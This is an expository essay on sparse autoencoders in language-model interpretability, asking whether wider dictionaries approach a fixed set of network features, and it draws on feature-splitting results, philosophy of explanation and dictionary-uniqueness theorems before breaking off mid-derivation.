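# Do wider sparse dictionaries approach a fixed set of features in a neural network?

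## What a sparse dictionary is and what happens when it is widened

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. The SAE rewrites that activity as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, called the dictionary. Researchers treat each entry as a candidate for something the larger network represents, such as a language, a city or a kind of programming error. They also choose the number of entries, which is called the dictionary's width.

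The choice matters because a wide dictionary often has several narrow entries where a smaller one had a single broad entry. Researchers call this feature splitting. If entries keep splitting as width increases, perhaps the network has no fixed set of features, and the right level of detail depends on what somebody wants to explain. Another possibility is that the network has a very large but fixed set of features, and wider dictionaries pick out more of them, as a stronger microscope shows more detail. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise described its second public collection of SAEs as a microscope for its Gemma language models. Whether the comparison holds for width depends on what a dictionary is and how training produces one.

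### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At any point in the stack, the model's state for one token is a list of numbers called the activation vector. We can picture it as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. In some parts of the network, each number is the output of one neuron, so the obvious way to interpret the vector is neuron by neuron.

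Looking for a single concept in each neuron mostly fails. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons and found one neuron that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They also looked for a neuron that represented Arabic script. Only one neuron had any Arabic among the 20 examples that activated it most strongly, and only one of those examples was Arabic. Yet their dictionary later showed that the model did represent Arabic script.

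The usual explanation is superposition. From here on, a feature means a property that the network itself represents. A network in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two on-off features share one number. The first feature adds 1 to the number and the second subtracts 1, so a positive value means the first is on and a negative value means the second is on. The code fails only when both are on, because they cancel to 0, which is also the value when neither is on. If each feature is on independently for one input in a hundred, both are on for one input in ten thousand.

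Three features can fit into two dimensions with their directions 120 degrees apart. When only one is active, a simple decoder recovers it exactly. When all three are active at equal strength, they sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this from none being active. The arrangement therefore requires features that are rarely active together. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the condition that far fewer features are active at one time than there are neurons, and that there are far fewer neurons than features.

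A neuron with mixed responses does not prove superposition, though. Suppose two features lie at right angles, one on each neuron. If both are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the features are still at right angles and no information is lost. Shi and colleagues use this case to show that a neuron's responses depend on the orientation of the coordinate axes. With or without superposition, the goal is to find a set of directions, which need not line up with the neurons.

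### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE looks for such directions without any labels. Given an activation vector x, its encoder computes one number for each of the m entries in the dictionary:

z = ReLU(E x + b)

Here E is a matrix of learned weights, b is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector:

x̂ = D z + c

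The dictionary is the set of m columns of the matrix D, each a direction in activation space. The reconstruction x̂ is a constant offset c, plus z₁ times the first direction, plus z₂ times the second, and so on. Usually m is much larger than the number of dimensions in activation space, but on any one input most of the z values are zero. A latent is one entry of the trained dictionary, made up of a direction and a rule for when it is active.

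Training minimizes a loss with two parts:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first part is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the size of the activations, and the coefficient λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Bricken and colleagues used this kind of loss. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) multiplied each z in the penalty by the length of its direction. Without this factor, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate.

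*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) drops the L1 penalty and instead keeps only the k largest values of z on each input, setting the rest to zero. The loss is then just the reconstruction error. This lets the analyst set the number of active latents directly, and it avoids the L1 penalty's side effect of shrinking all activations toward zero. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) uses a third design for Google's Gemma 2 models. Each latent has its own learned threshold, and the loss penalizes the number of active latents, however large their activations are. That number, averaged over inputs, is called L0.

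For example, suppose the activations have two dimensions, the offsets are zero, and x = (3.1, 4.0). The dictionary has two entries, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the encoder scores each by its dot product with x, giving 3.1 and 4.0. With k = 2, the reconstruction is 3.1 × (1, 0) + 4.0 × (0, 1), which equals x exactly. With k = 1, the encoder keeps only the second entry, so the reconstruction is (0, 4.0) and the squared error is 3.1², or 9.61.

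If the dictionary is widened by one entry, (0.6, 0.8), the new entry's score is 0.6 × 3.1 + 0.8 × 4.0 = 5.06. This is the highest of the three, so with k = 1 only the new entry is kept. The reconstruction becomes (3.036, 4.048), with a squared error of 0.0064. The L1 loss is also lower with the new entry. At λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.1 × 7.1 = 0.71 when x is described with the two original entries, and 0.0064 + 0.1 × 5.06 ≈ 0.51 with the new entry alone.

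The new entry lowers the loss by the same amount whether the network has one feature along (0.6, 0.8) or two features along the axes that were both active on this input. A latent and a feature therefore need different names. Early papers used "feature" for both, but Lieberum and colleagues adopted "latent" for the learned direction, to distinguish it from the features that supposedly make up the network's activations. The width of a dictionary is a setting and doesn't estimate how many features the network has. The same researchers warned that the more than 30 million latents in their collection probably overlap a good deal.

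We also can't use reconstruction error to choose the right width. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with k = 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly by placing latents densely throughout the space. This dictionary would be as sparse as possible but would reveal no structure.

### What the analyst sets and what training fixes

Before training, the analyst chooses the width, the sparsity, the place in the network and the text. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, provides SAEs with a range of widths and sparsities for four selected layers of each Gemma 3 model. They are trained on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The widths are about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and 1 million, and the targets for L0 are 10, 50 and 150. A user can therefore describe the same activations at four widths and three levels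 of sparsity.

Researchers also use judgment to choose the layer. Templeton and colleagues worked halfway through Anthropic's production model Claude 3 Sonnet because they expected abstract features there and because the residual stream took less computation to work with than the neurons. Gao and colleagues went five-sixths of the way into OpenAI's GPT-4, aiming for a layer rich in features but not yet specialized for predicting the next token. A dictionary can only pick up what occurs in its training text. McDougall and colleagues used text from the same distribution as the models' original training data, then adjusted the SAEs on conversations for the chat versions.

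Training then sets everything else: the directions, the encoder weights, and the offsets or thresholds. Nobody specifies in advance which directions the SAE should find. Researchers or other language models name the latents afterwards by examining the texts on which each one is active. Arabic script, for example, makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one of Bricken and colleagues' latents is active. When they set that latent to zero, the network predicted Arabic text less well, so the latent tracks something that affects the output. Latents of this kind are usually not copies of individual neurons. For 82% of the latents that Templeton and colleagues checked in their smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent.

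Training also determines how many of a dictionary's latents are used. Some are dead, meaning they practically never activate. In Templeton and colleagues' three dictionaries, of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, the dead share was roughly 2%, 35% and 65%. The largest had only about 12 million live latents, so from the smallest dictionary to the largest, the number of live latents grew about elevenfold, while the nominal width grew about thirty-twofold. The dead share depends partly on training technique. Gao and colleagues kept it to 7% in a 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4 by using better initialization and an extra loss term that revives dead latents. Because the dead share varies, comparisons by nominal width need some care.

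### What widening does

The argument began with an observation about base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of increasing width on the same one-layer model, holding the penalty coefficient fixed. The dictionary of width 512 had one latent for base64, which appeared to be active on all of it. The dictionary of width 4,096 had three, which together were active on roughly the same text, and the dictionary of width 16,384 had many more.

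Two of the three latents were easy to interpret, since one responded more to letters and the other to digits. The digit latent also did much less to promote another digit as the next token. The researchers traced this to tokenization. Two adjacent digits would normally form a single token, so a digit standing alone is evidence that the next token is not a digit. The third latent looked arbitrary until they noticed that it responded strongly to a token that encodes six spaces in a row. Its top examples turned out to contain base64 that decodes to readable text, while none of the top examples for the other two did.

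Each of the finer base64 latents had its own pattern of activity, and at least one difference between them made sense in terms of what the model predicts next, so the split was not random. Latents for the word "the" split in a similar way. In the dictionary of width 512, a latent for "the" in mathematical prose promoted general continuations such as "denominator" and "theorem". At width 16,384, one latent for "the" in machine learning text promoted "dataset" and "classifier", and another for abstract algebra promoted "quotient" and "subgroup". One of the still wider dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts.

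Templeton and colleagues found the same pattern in a far larger model. The 1-million dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the 4-million dictionary had two, and the 34-million dictionary had eleven. No latent literally divided, because each dictionary was trained separately. The researchers matched latents across the three by how close their directions were and by their related meanings. Splitting is therefore something researchers identify by comparing dictionaries after training, and the result depends on how they measure similarity.

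More general evidence also suggests that wide dictionaries hold narrower latents. Lieberum and colleagues trained a series of dictionaries on the same activations, doubling the width each time from about 16,000 to 524,000. Wider dictionaries reconstructed the activations better at a given sparsity, and most of their latents were active on fewer tokens, although a cluster of very frequently active ones remained. However, the researchers thought it plausible that the sparsity penalty pushes wide dictionaries to learn frequent combinations of features they already cover, at the expense of new features. The third entry in the worked example above would be such a combination if the network's features lay along the two axes.

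Latents can merge as well as split when a dictionary is widened, so a fine latent can have more than one coarse parent, and the links between widths do not form a simple tree. Bricken and colleagues found this when they followed three latents for technical writing from the 512-entry dictionary into wider ones, linking two latents when the similarity of their activations exceeded about 0.4. The exact shape of the graph depends somewhat on this threshold, which they chose partly to keep the graph readable. Still, latents generally tended to become more specific as the dictionaries widened, and the researchers conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealized set of "true features".

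Some latents in wide dictionaries have no visible parent in narrower ones. Near the San Francisco latents, Templeton and colleagues found a group concerned with earthquakes in the 4-million and 34-million dictionaries. The same neighborhood of the 1-million dictionary had no such group, and the nearest latents there did not seem related to earthquakes. The larger dictionaries also had latents for rarer concepts. Widening a dictionary therefore adds new concepts as well as refining those it already covered, and a count of new latents does not distinguish the two.

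The base64 and San Francisco cases date from 2023 and 2024, and both compare only a few widths. Results from a longer sweep in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) complicate those findings. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg trained dictionaries at every power of two from 512 to 131,072 on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. Many latents from the small dictionaries had a match at every larger width tested, and some broad latents disappeared as width grew, then came back when it grew further.

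## Stating the rival readings so that they predict different things

Broad latents that disappear and later return could be evidence for or against a fixed set of features, depending on what a fixed set should produce as dictionaries get wider. Both sides have to state their predictions about this in advance, or each can claim that any result supports its view.

### The conjecture of 2023

On the fixed-set reading, a network has a definite, finite set of features, and wider dictionaries recover more of it. The idea goes back to Bricken and colleagues, who conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealized set. They supposed that the true features often come in groups, and that the network represents the features in a group with very similar directions. A narrow dictionary has too few latents to give each feature its own, so it learns one for the whole group. This latent covers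 roughly the same inputs as the group's features combined, but it is less specific than any of them.

The closeness needs explaining because overlapping directions interfere, and earlier work on toy models had described networks as spreading their features roughly evenly. Bricken and colleagues suspected that related features sit close together mainly because they have similar effects. Suppose a network has separate features for periods in several kinds of text. They would all predict a space followed by a capital letter, so they would produce similar neuron activations.

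The conjecture also explained why many latents in narrow dictionaries seemed to be active on every instance of a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word, and on nothing else. These latents were puzzling because a network can learn what usually follows a given token without this layer, so a feature for the token alone would waste neurons. If the conjecture is right, the network instead has many features for "P" in different contexts, and a narrow dictionary combines them into single latents. Wider dictionaries did contain latents for "P" in specific contexts, and their effects on the prediction differed accordingly.

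This reading leaves very little of the puzzle about splitting, because the network doesn't change when researchers train a wider dictionary on it. Finding eleven San Francisco latents where there had been one would only show that the first dictionary had too few entries. The number of features, on this reading, no more depends on the dictionary's width than the number of people in a crowd depends on the camera. Choosing a width also becomes a practical matter. Bricken and colleagues pointed out that a narrow dictionary could summarize a large model's features.

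The reading that wider dictionaries approach a finite set of features risks being impossible to refute, because its defenders can answer each new round of splitting by saying that the dictionary is still too narrow. It also goes beyond the original conjecture, under which an unlimited dictionary might return an infinite set. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, and they allowed that the search for a "correct number of features" might not be a well-posed problem.

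### When extra detail is a discovery

Peng and colleagues compare training larger SAEs to building larger particle accelerators. If researchers scale the dictionaries properly, which includes setting the sparsity well, they should recover more and more of the fundamental particles. When a larger accelerator reveals a new particle, the electron stays on the list, so this comparison suggests that latents already found should stay too. The microscope comparison suggests instead that narrow latents should permanently replace broad ones, because when a stronger microscope shows that one blob is two dots, the blob drops off the list of things in the specimen.

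Neither comparison shows that the extra detail is there. The philosopher Ian Hacking, in *Microscopes*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*, discusses how biologists came to trust what they saw. As late as the 1860s they were still arguing about whether the globules visible in living tissue were part of the tissue, when in fact the instrument produced them. More magnification would not have helped, because a lens can enlarge two dots into one bigger blur. The important property is resolution, the ability to show the two dots separately.

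Hacking gives the example of small dark dots that appear in blood platelets under an electron microscope. His laboratory teacher, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that the dots were artifacts. Skaer photographed the same platelets with a fluorescence microscope, which works on unrelated physical principles, and found the dots in exactly the same places. Hacking argues that it would be a preposterous coincidence if two such different processes produced identical arrangements of dots that were not in the cell.

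Researchers usually train dictionaries of different widths on the same activations with the same loss, so a match between them doesn't give us that kind of evidence. It is more like a match between two photographs from one microscope at different settings. If the sparsity penalty favors latents for common combinations, it will favor them in every dictionary wide enough to hold them, and a match between two such dictionaries would be evidence about the penalty. To use Hacking's argument, researchers have to change whatever they suspect of causing the artifact, such as the loss or the training text.

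Hacking describes two further sources of confidence, and both have counterparts here. Biologists inject fluid into one part of a cell and watch what happens, much as Bricken and colleagues set their Arabic latent to zero and watched the predictions get worse. Biologists also look at tiny metal grids that a manufacturer has made by drawing a large lettered grid and shrinking it. Every kind of microscope shows the same letters, and biologists know the letters are there because somebody drew them. The equivalent for SAEs is artificial data built from features that the researchers chose.

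### The interest-relative reading

According to the interest-relative reading, no dictionary width gives the true features, and the right level of detail depends on what the researcher wants to explain. The philosophers behind this reading did not think that every level of detail is equally good.

In the 1970s Hilary Putnam asked why a rigid square peg, slightly less than an inch across, goes through a square hole one inch wide but not through a round hole one inch wide. In principle a physicist could calculate the path of every atom in the peg and deduce that it never gets through the round hole. Putnam thought this would be a terrible explanation, if it was one at all. This finer description is correct, but it explains less than saying that the peg is rigid and its corners are too far apart, which would be just as true of a peg made of something else.

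Alan Garfinkel added that a why-question usually contains an implicit contrast. In his best-known example, a priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies that banks are where the money is. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robs instead of working, but Sutton explained why he robs banks rather than other places. The blog post *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena*, which calls the story apocryphal, says that in general an answer has to explain why the fact holds and none of the alternatives does. The right answer therefore depends on which alternatives the question is about.

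Another of Garfinkel's examples, in which a fox eats a rabbit, is closer to the question of grain. The exact routes the animals took explain why this fox caught the rabbit at this moment. But a large fox population may better explain why the rabbit got eaten at all, because another fox would probably have caught it if the routes had differed slightly.

The base64 latents behave the same way. The single base64 latent in the narrowest dictionary explains well why the one-layer model predicted more base64 rather than an English word. An explanation using the three more specific latents would hide what they have in common. But the single latent doesn't help explain why the model predicts a letter next rather than a digit. For that, we need the latent for digits.

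Perspectival realists, who hold that science gives real knowledge but always from some standpoint, take the idea further. Ronald Giere compared scientific instruments to color vision. People with and without red-green color blindness see the same surface differently, but both respond to real properties of the light, and both see the surface from a standpoint. Michela Massimi has discussed models of the atomic nucleus, which physicists have learned about by treating it both as a drop of liquid and as particles arranged in shells, although the two pictures conflict. For a dictionary, the standpoint would consist of the width, the sparsity setting, the training text and the inquirer's question. The network would still determine whether an answer is correct, but not which questions to ask.

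I think this is a strong position about explanation, but it doesn't by itself show that features depend on interests. Putnam's peg consists of atoms whatever anybody asks about it. We would need a further premise, that a feature is nothing more than a unit of explanation. That premise is false on the fixed-set reading, which takes features to be properties that the network itself represents. Giere and Massimi would question whether anyone could list those properties without taking some standpoint, but their arguments come from the practice of other sciences, and networks might be an easier case.

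### Choosing a width by task

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, reach a conclusion that is easy to mistake for the interest-relative reading. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit breaks down into others. They compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries on the small language model GPT-2, along with two dictionaries for a Gemma 2 model. By moving latents from one dictionary into another, they found that narrow dictionaries lack information that wider ones capture. They also found that many latents in a wide dictionary are mixtures, such as one for Einstein that breaks down into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people.

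They infer that no single width gives a unique and complete dictionary of atomic features, and they advise trying several widths and using whichever suits the task. At one point they call the choice of size "subjective", but they also write that they are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and that anyone who wants to identify such units will need other methods.

So the conclusion is about the dictionary as an instrument. A biologist uses a weak lens to count cells and a strong one to look inside them, which doesn't imply that cells depend on the biologist's interests. People could accept all of Leask and colleagues' results and recommendations whether or not they believe in a fixed set of features. Leask and colleagues also acknowledge that their evidence is limited to two language models and includes no dictionaries as large as those that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude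 3 Sonnet.

### Finite, unique and independent of interests

The claim that a network has a fixed set of features can mean that the set is finite, that it is unique, or that it doesn't depend on anybody's interests. None of these implies either of the others, and much of the confusion comes from treating them as one claim.

Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colors and three shapes. Suppose every input has exactly one color and one shape, each either fully on or off. A dictionary with six entries, one for each color and each shape, can rebuild every activation exactly with two entries active. A dictionary with nine entries, one for each pairing such as "blue square", can do the same with only one active. So two different finite dictionaries work for this network, whatever a researcher wants to know.

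We could choose between the lists by adding a rule. We would choose the six-entry list if we prefer short dictionaries, and the nine-entry list if we prefer few active entries, as the sparsity penalty does. A defender of the interest-relative reading will reply that the choice of rule reflects our interests. Peng and colleagues do prove that the efficient sparse dictionary is unique under certain conditions, one of which is, roughly, that the features occur in every combination up to the maximum number active at once. The example breaks this condition, since no input is both blue and red. Uniqueness therefore depends on how features occur together in the data, and a finite count doesn't guarantee it.

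Suppose a network stores a compass heading as a point on a circle, and we want a dictionary that can rebuild every heading exactly with one active entry and has no unnecessary entries. Only one dictionary meets these requirements, and it is infinite because it has an entry for every direction on the circle. Once we have fixed the requirements, the dictionary doesn't depend on what we hope to explain.

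The constellations illustrate the remaining case. The International Astronomical Union recognizes 88 of them, so there is a single, finite official list. But the groupings reflect what people on Earth found striking or useful, and astronomers elsewhere in the galaxy would have no reason to draw the same borders.

An experiment can bear on one of these claims without settling the others. If the number of distinct latents stopped growing at some width, that would be evidence for a finite set, but with a different training method the number might level off at a different set. If two training runs gave different dictionaries, that would count against uniqueness, or against the training method, but it would not show that the difference depended on anyone's interests.

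### Several real grains

Coarse and fine descriptions could also both be right. In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) illustrates this with pictures made of 900 black and white dots. A program prints ten black dots, then ten white dots, and so on to form vertical bars, and random noise then flips some of the dots. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but sending the rule for the bars with a list of exceptions often takes fewer. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if nobody ever finds that description.

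If noise flips a quarter of the dots, listing the exceptions takes about 730 bits (900 dots at 0.81 bits each). Stating the rule takes a few more bits, but the total is still less than 900 bits, so the bars are real. If noise flips half of the dots, listing the exceptions saves no bits and the pattern is gone.

Dennett then imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple rule and accepts a lot of errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, and uses a more complicated rule with fewer errors. Brown says that the complicated pattern is more real. Jones replies that the simple one takes far less work and earns just as much money. Dennett sides with neither, since both patterns are in the data and the choice between them depends on how much effort and error a person is willing to accept. A wide dictionary is like Brown's rule, since it has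 more entries and leaves less error, and a narrow one is like Jones's.

The test does exclude some descriptions. Dennett considers a scheme that gives every possible picture its own name. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible pictures, so a name can take as many bits as the picture itself, and the scheme saves nothing. The infinitely wide dictionary that Gao and colleagues warned about, with an entry for every activation, also saves nothing, because identifying the active entry would take as much information as writing out the activation.

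Dennett does not think there is a single correct pattern, but he holds that patterns exist independently of our interests, which only select among them. He also thinks that two patterns can make conflicting predictions without any deeper fact to settle which is correct. This is a stronger claim than saying that one pattern is a coarser version of the other. The six-entry and nine-entry dictionaries for colors and shapes could disagree in this way if the network occasionally produced a faint blue square. The six-entry dictionary could represent it as weak blue with a strong square, while the nine-entry dictionary would have to treat part of the difference in strength as error.

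Higher-level patterns can be real even if the bottom level is fixed. Another of Dennett's examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. The cells are a definite inventory, yet a large enough arrangement of them can play chess. An observer who knows this can predict its next state far more easily by thinking about good chess moves than by tracking trillions of cells. A network could likewise have both real coarser patterns and a finite set of atomic features, meaning features in the fixed set that aren't made up of others in it. The fixed-set reading would then be right about the bottom level, though, as Dennett argues, it would sometimes be better to use a higher one.

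### Where the fixed set might be

People who believe in a fixed set can still disagree about which latents belong to it. The 2023 conjecture is that the true features are among the finest latents. Bricken and colleagues argued for this using the latent for "the" in physics text. If the network represented "the" and physics separately, it would have to add what tends to follow "the" to what tends to appear in physics, which limits how sharp its prediction can be. A dedicated feature for "the" in physics avoids that limit, so it could improve the network's predictions. They thought this was at least part of the explanation, but granted that the sparsity penalty might exaggerate the effect. If they are right, splitting should continue until every feature has its own latent and then stop.

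The true features might instead be coarser, with the fine latents as composites of them, like "blue square". A dictionary could then keep growing long after it had covered every feature, because even 100 features form 4,950 pairs and many more groups of three. We could therefore infer very little about the number of features from continued growth. If this reading is right, researchers should be able to rebuild the fine latents from a few coarser ones, and the fine latents should become less common when researchers allow more latents to be active at once.

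In Peng and colleagues' version, features exist at several levels of generality. In one of their dictionaries, latents for food, potatoes and hash browns form a chain, and all three could be atomic. A dictionary of medium width may have no room for the whole chain, so its latents each combine the broad feature with a narrow one, and none covers the broad feature alone. A much wider dictionary has a separate latent for each feature. Unlike the 2023 conjecture, this version predicts that a broad latent lost to splitting should eventually come back as dictionaries get wider.

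Finally, the members of the set may be continuous quantities. Latents would then cut each quantity into slices, as a finite dictionary would do with the compass heading. Bricken and colleagues raised this as a possible reason why splitting continued. The network could have a small, definite number of such quantities while the number of latents grew without limit, because more slices always give a slightly better reconstruction.

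These predictions are comparable only if other things stay equal, including the share of dead latents. The sparsity setting matters too, because one that is too strict can produce composites even if the network has definite features. The last two rows of the table, Dennett's view and the interest-relative reading, differ from the first four because they imply little about which latents training will produce. Their predictions are mostly about how well the resulting dictionaries work.

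| Reading | Broad latents as width grows | New narrow latents | If widening continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set among the finest latents | Split and do not return | Are single features and do not break down into others | Splitting stops when every feature has an entry |
| Fixed set among coarser latents | May give way to composites, but return when more latents can be active | Are mostly composites of a few coarser features | New composites keep appearing after the features have run out |
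| Fixed set at several levels of generality | Often persist; some vanish at middling widths and return at larger ones | Are composites at middling widths and single features at large ones | The stock of persistent latents grows, then levels off |
| Fixed set of continuous quantities | Give way to neighboring slices | Lie next to each other along a curve or surface | Splitting has no natural end, but the number of quantities stays the same |
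| Several real grains | Still give a short description that predicts well | Give a longer description with less error | Several widths pass the compression test, and none is the only real one |
| Interest-relative | Remain the best answer to some questions | Are the best answer to others | No width is best for every task, and no test of the network singles out one list |

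## Deriving what a finite true set would imply

If a network has a fixed set of features, we should be able to work out which of them a dictionary of a given width will find. Peng and colleagues do this by making one assumption about the network and proving what follows. They verified their theorems with the proof checker Lean, so the remaining doubt is whether real networks meet the theorems' assumptions.

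### The postulate

Let f(x) be the activation vector that the network produces for an input x. The assumption, which they call a postulate, is that

f(x) = A z(x)

Here A is a matrix whose M columns are unit vectors in d dimensions. The vector z(x) gives the strengths of the M features on x. No strength is negative, and at most K are above zero. M and K are unknown properties of the network, whereas the analyst chooses the corresponding numbers for a trained dictionary, its width m and sparsity k.

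Since M is usually much larger than d, many different lists z could produce the same vector. To rule this out, the postulate includes a condition called lower restricted isometry. For some constant γ above zero,

‖A v‖ ≥ γ ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2K nonzero entries

Under this condition, no combination of up to 2K directions comes close to canceling out. The limit is 2K because two lists with K active features each can differ in at most 2K places. If two such lists gave the same activation vector, A times their difference would be zero, which is possible under the condition only if the lists are identical.

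Three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, can serve as an example of feature directions. If only one feature is active at a time, the condition applies only to pairs of directions. The worst case is two directions at equal strength. Their sum has length 1 and v = (1, 1) has length 1.41, so γ is 0.71. If two features can be active together, the condition applies to all three directions at once, and it fails because the three sum to zero.

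The condition also limits the cosine between two features' directions to at most 1 − γ². In the 2023 conjecture, the features of a group have very similar directions, which the condition allows only if γ is small. For example, a pair with a cosine of 0.95 requires γ to be 0.22 or less, and the theorem about narrow dictionaries, discussed below, becomes much weaker as γ falls.

### Earlier uniqueness theorems

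Researchers learned sparse dictionaries from images and sounds long before they applied them to language models, and had already asked when the learned dictionary is unique. Two dictionaries count as the same here if they differ only in the order or length of their entries, since scaling an entry's activations can compensate for a change in its length.

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, gave an early proof. It needs K + 1 samples from every possible set of K features. It also assumes that any rival dictionary satisfies a non-cancellation condition like the one above, and that the rival's activations meet several requirements. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, dropped these assumptions about the rival. With 100 features, two active at a time, there are 4,950 possible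 pairs, so the older theorem needs 14,850 samples. Hillar and Sommer's main theorem needs about 49 million, but they also proved versions for randomly drawn samples that need only 14,850.

In the simplest case, only one feature is active at a time, so every sample lies along one of the original directions. Any other dictionary that also uses one entry per sample must have an entry along each of those directions. Two features cannot share an entry, because their directions would then be parallel, so the entries of the two dictionaries match one to one.

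Both theorems compare dictionaries with the same number of entries and the same sparsity, so they are little help to an analyst who knows neither M nor K. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) extends the results to noisy data and shows that an analyst can recover some or all of the original entries even after overestimating the size of the dictionary. Its guarantees can also hold when only a modest share of the possible combinations of features occurs in the data.

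### No other efficient dictionary

Theorem 1 of Peng and colleagues lets the rival's size and sparsity vary. They call a rival dictionary efficient if it satisfies the isometry condition and at least one of the following holds:

- it has the same size and sparsity as the true one (m = M and k = K);
- it uses fewer active entries (k < K), whatever its size;
- it has fewer entries and uses less than twice as many at once (m < M and k < 2K).

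The theorem also requires the features to vary enough, a condition called richness. For any set S of K features, the strengths of these features on inputs where no others are active form a cloud of points, Z_S, in a K-dimensional space E_S. The features are rich if, for every S, no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces of E_S covers Z_S. For K = 2, this means that every pair of features must occur together in infinitely many different proportions.

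If the features are rich, the only efficient dictionary that reproduces f(x) exactly on every input is the true one, apart from the order of its entries.

The example of three colors and three shapes shows why the proportions matter. The nine-entry dictionary, with entries such as "blue square", needed only one active entry partly because no input was both blue and red. If all 15 pairs of the six features could occur, but each feature was still either fully on or off, a dictionary with one entry for each pair would again need only one active entry. But if the strengths vary, the combinations of "blue" and "square" fill part of a plane, which no finite dictionary can cover using one entry at a time.

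The proof starts from the same idea. The activation vectors produced by a set of K features fill a K-dimensional region, and a rival dictionary has only finitely many ways to choose its k active entries. By richness, one of these choices must cover the whole region, so k can't be less than K. If the rival has the same size and sparsity as the true dictionary, each set of K features spans the same subspace as some set of K rival entries. When two sets share only one feature, their subspaces meet in the line along that feature's direction. The subspaces of the matching rival entries must meet in the same line, so the rival has an entry for that feature.

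For smaller rivals, the researchers link each true direction to the rival entries needed to build it. By Hall's marriage theorem, each direction can be paired with a different entry if every set of directions is linked to at least as many entries as it has members. The researchers prove that every set meets this condition when k is below 2K. The rival therefore has at least M entries, which contradicts the assumption that it is smaller.

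The factor of two can't be improved in general. Suppose a network has features along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and only one is active at a time. A dictionary with just the first two directions reproduces every activation, but it needs two active entries for the third feature. When the directions are typical of randomly chosen ones, a smaller dictionary costs far more. A further theorem in the same paper shows that an exact dictionary of size m, where m is larger than d, then needs at least

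k ≥ 1 + (d − 1)(M − m)/M

active entries on some input. In 3,072 dimensions, the size of one of the embedding models they studied, leaving out a tenth of the entries would push k to at least 309.

Theorem 1 does not cover a rival dictionary that has M or more entries and allows more than K active entries. For example, replacing two of the true directions with two others in the same plane, slightly farther apart, gives a dictionary that still reproduces every input exactly. Each of the two original features is now a mixture of both new entries, so an input with only one of those features needs one extra active entry. An analyst who sets k slightly too high therefore loses the guarantee that an exact dictionary is the true one.

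### What a narrow dictionary recovers

Trained dictionaries are only approximate, and if a fixed set of features exists, most of them are probably too small to hold every feature. Theorem 2, called the recovery principle, deals with this case. Let pᵢ, the prevalence of feature i, be the share of inputs on which it is active, and rank the features from most to least prevalent. The tail mass T(m) is the total prevalence of the features after the first m. It equals the average number of active features per input that a dictionary holding only the m most prevalent features would miss.

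The theorem assumes that exactly K features are active on every input. Among the inputs where one feature is active, any other given feature must be absent from at least a fixed fraction ρ. The strengths of the active features must be spread over their whole range, with no values too rare or too concentrated. The trained dictionary must have k = K, satisfy the isometry condition, and have an error within a constant factor of the lowest possible for its width.

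Under these assumptions, a dictionary of width m recovers every feature for which

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where the constant C does not depend on m or M. Recovery means that some entry points in nearly the same direction as the feature, and that the latent is active on nearly the same inputs.

Any dictionary of width m can store the m most prevalent features, which would give an average squared error of at most K · T(m). A well-trained dictionary must therefore have an error of at most a constant times T(m). If it represented a much more prevalent feature badly, the resulting errors would be too frequent to stay within this limit. The hard part of the proof is showing that a low error requires the right directions, since a dictionary might instead build a good approximation from many different sets of entries.

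Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. With a very small vocabulary, this person might coin the word "sidewalktree". But that word would describe a tree standing alone poorly, so with room for more words it would be better to have "tree" and "sidewalk" separately.

### The power-law case

How many features the theorem covers depends on how quickly prevalence falls. Suppose it follows a power law, so that the feature ranked i has prevalence proportional to 1/iᵃ, with an exponent a above 1. Adding up the tail gives

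T(m) ≈ (constant) × m^(1−a) / (a − 1)

The theorem then covers the feature ranked i as long as 1/iᵃ is at least C · m^(1−a)/(a − 1). Solving for i gives

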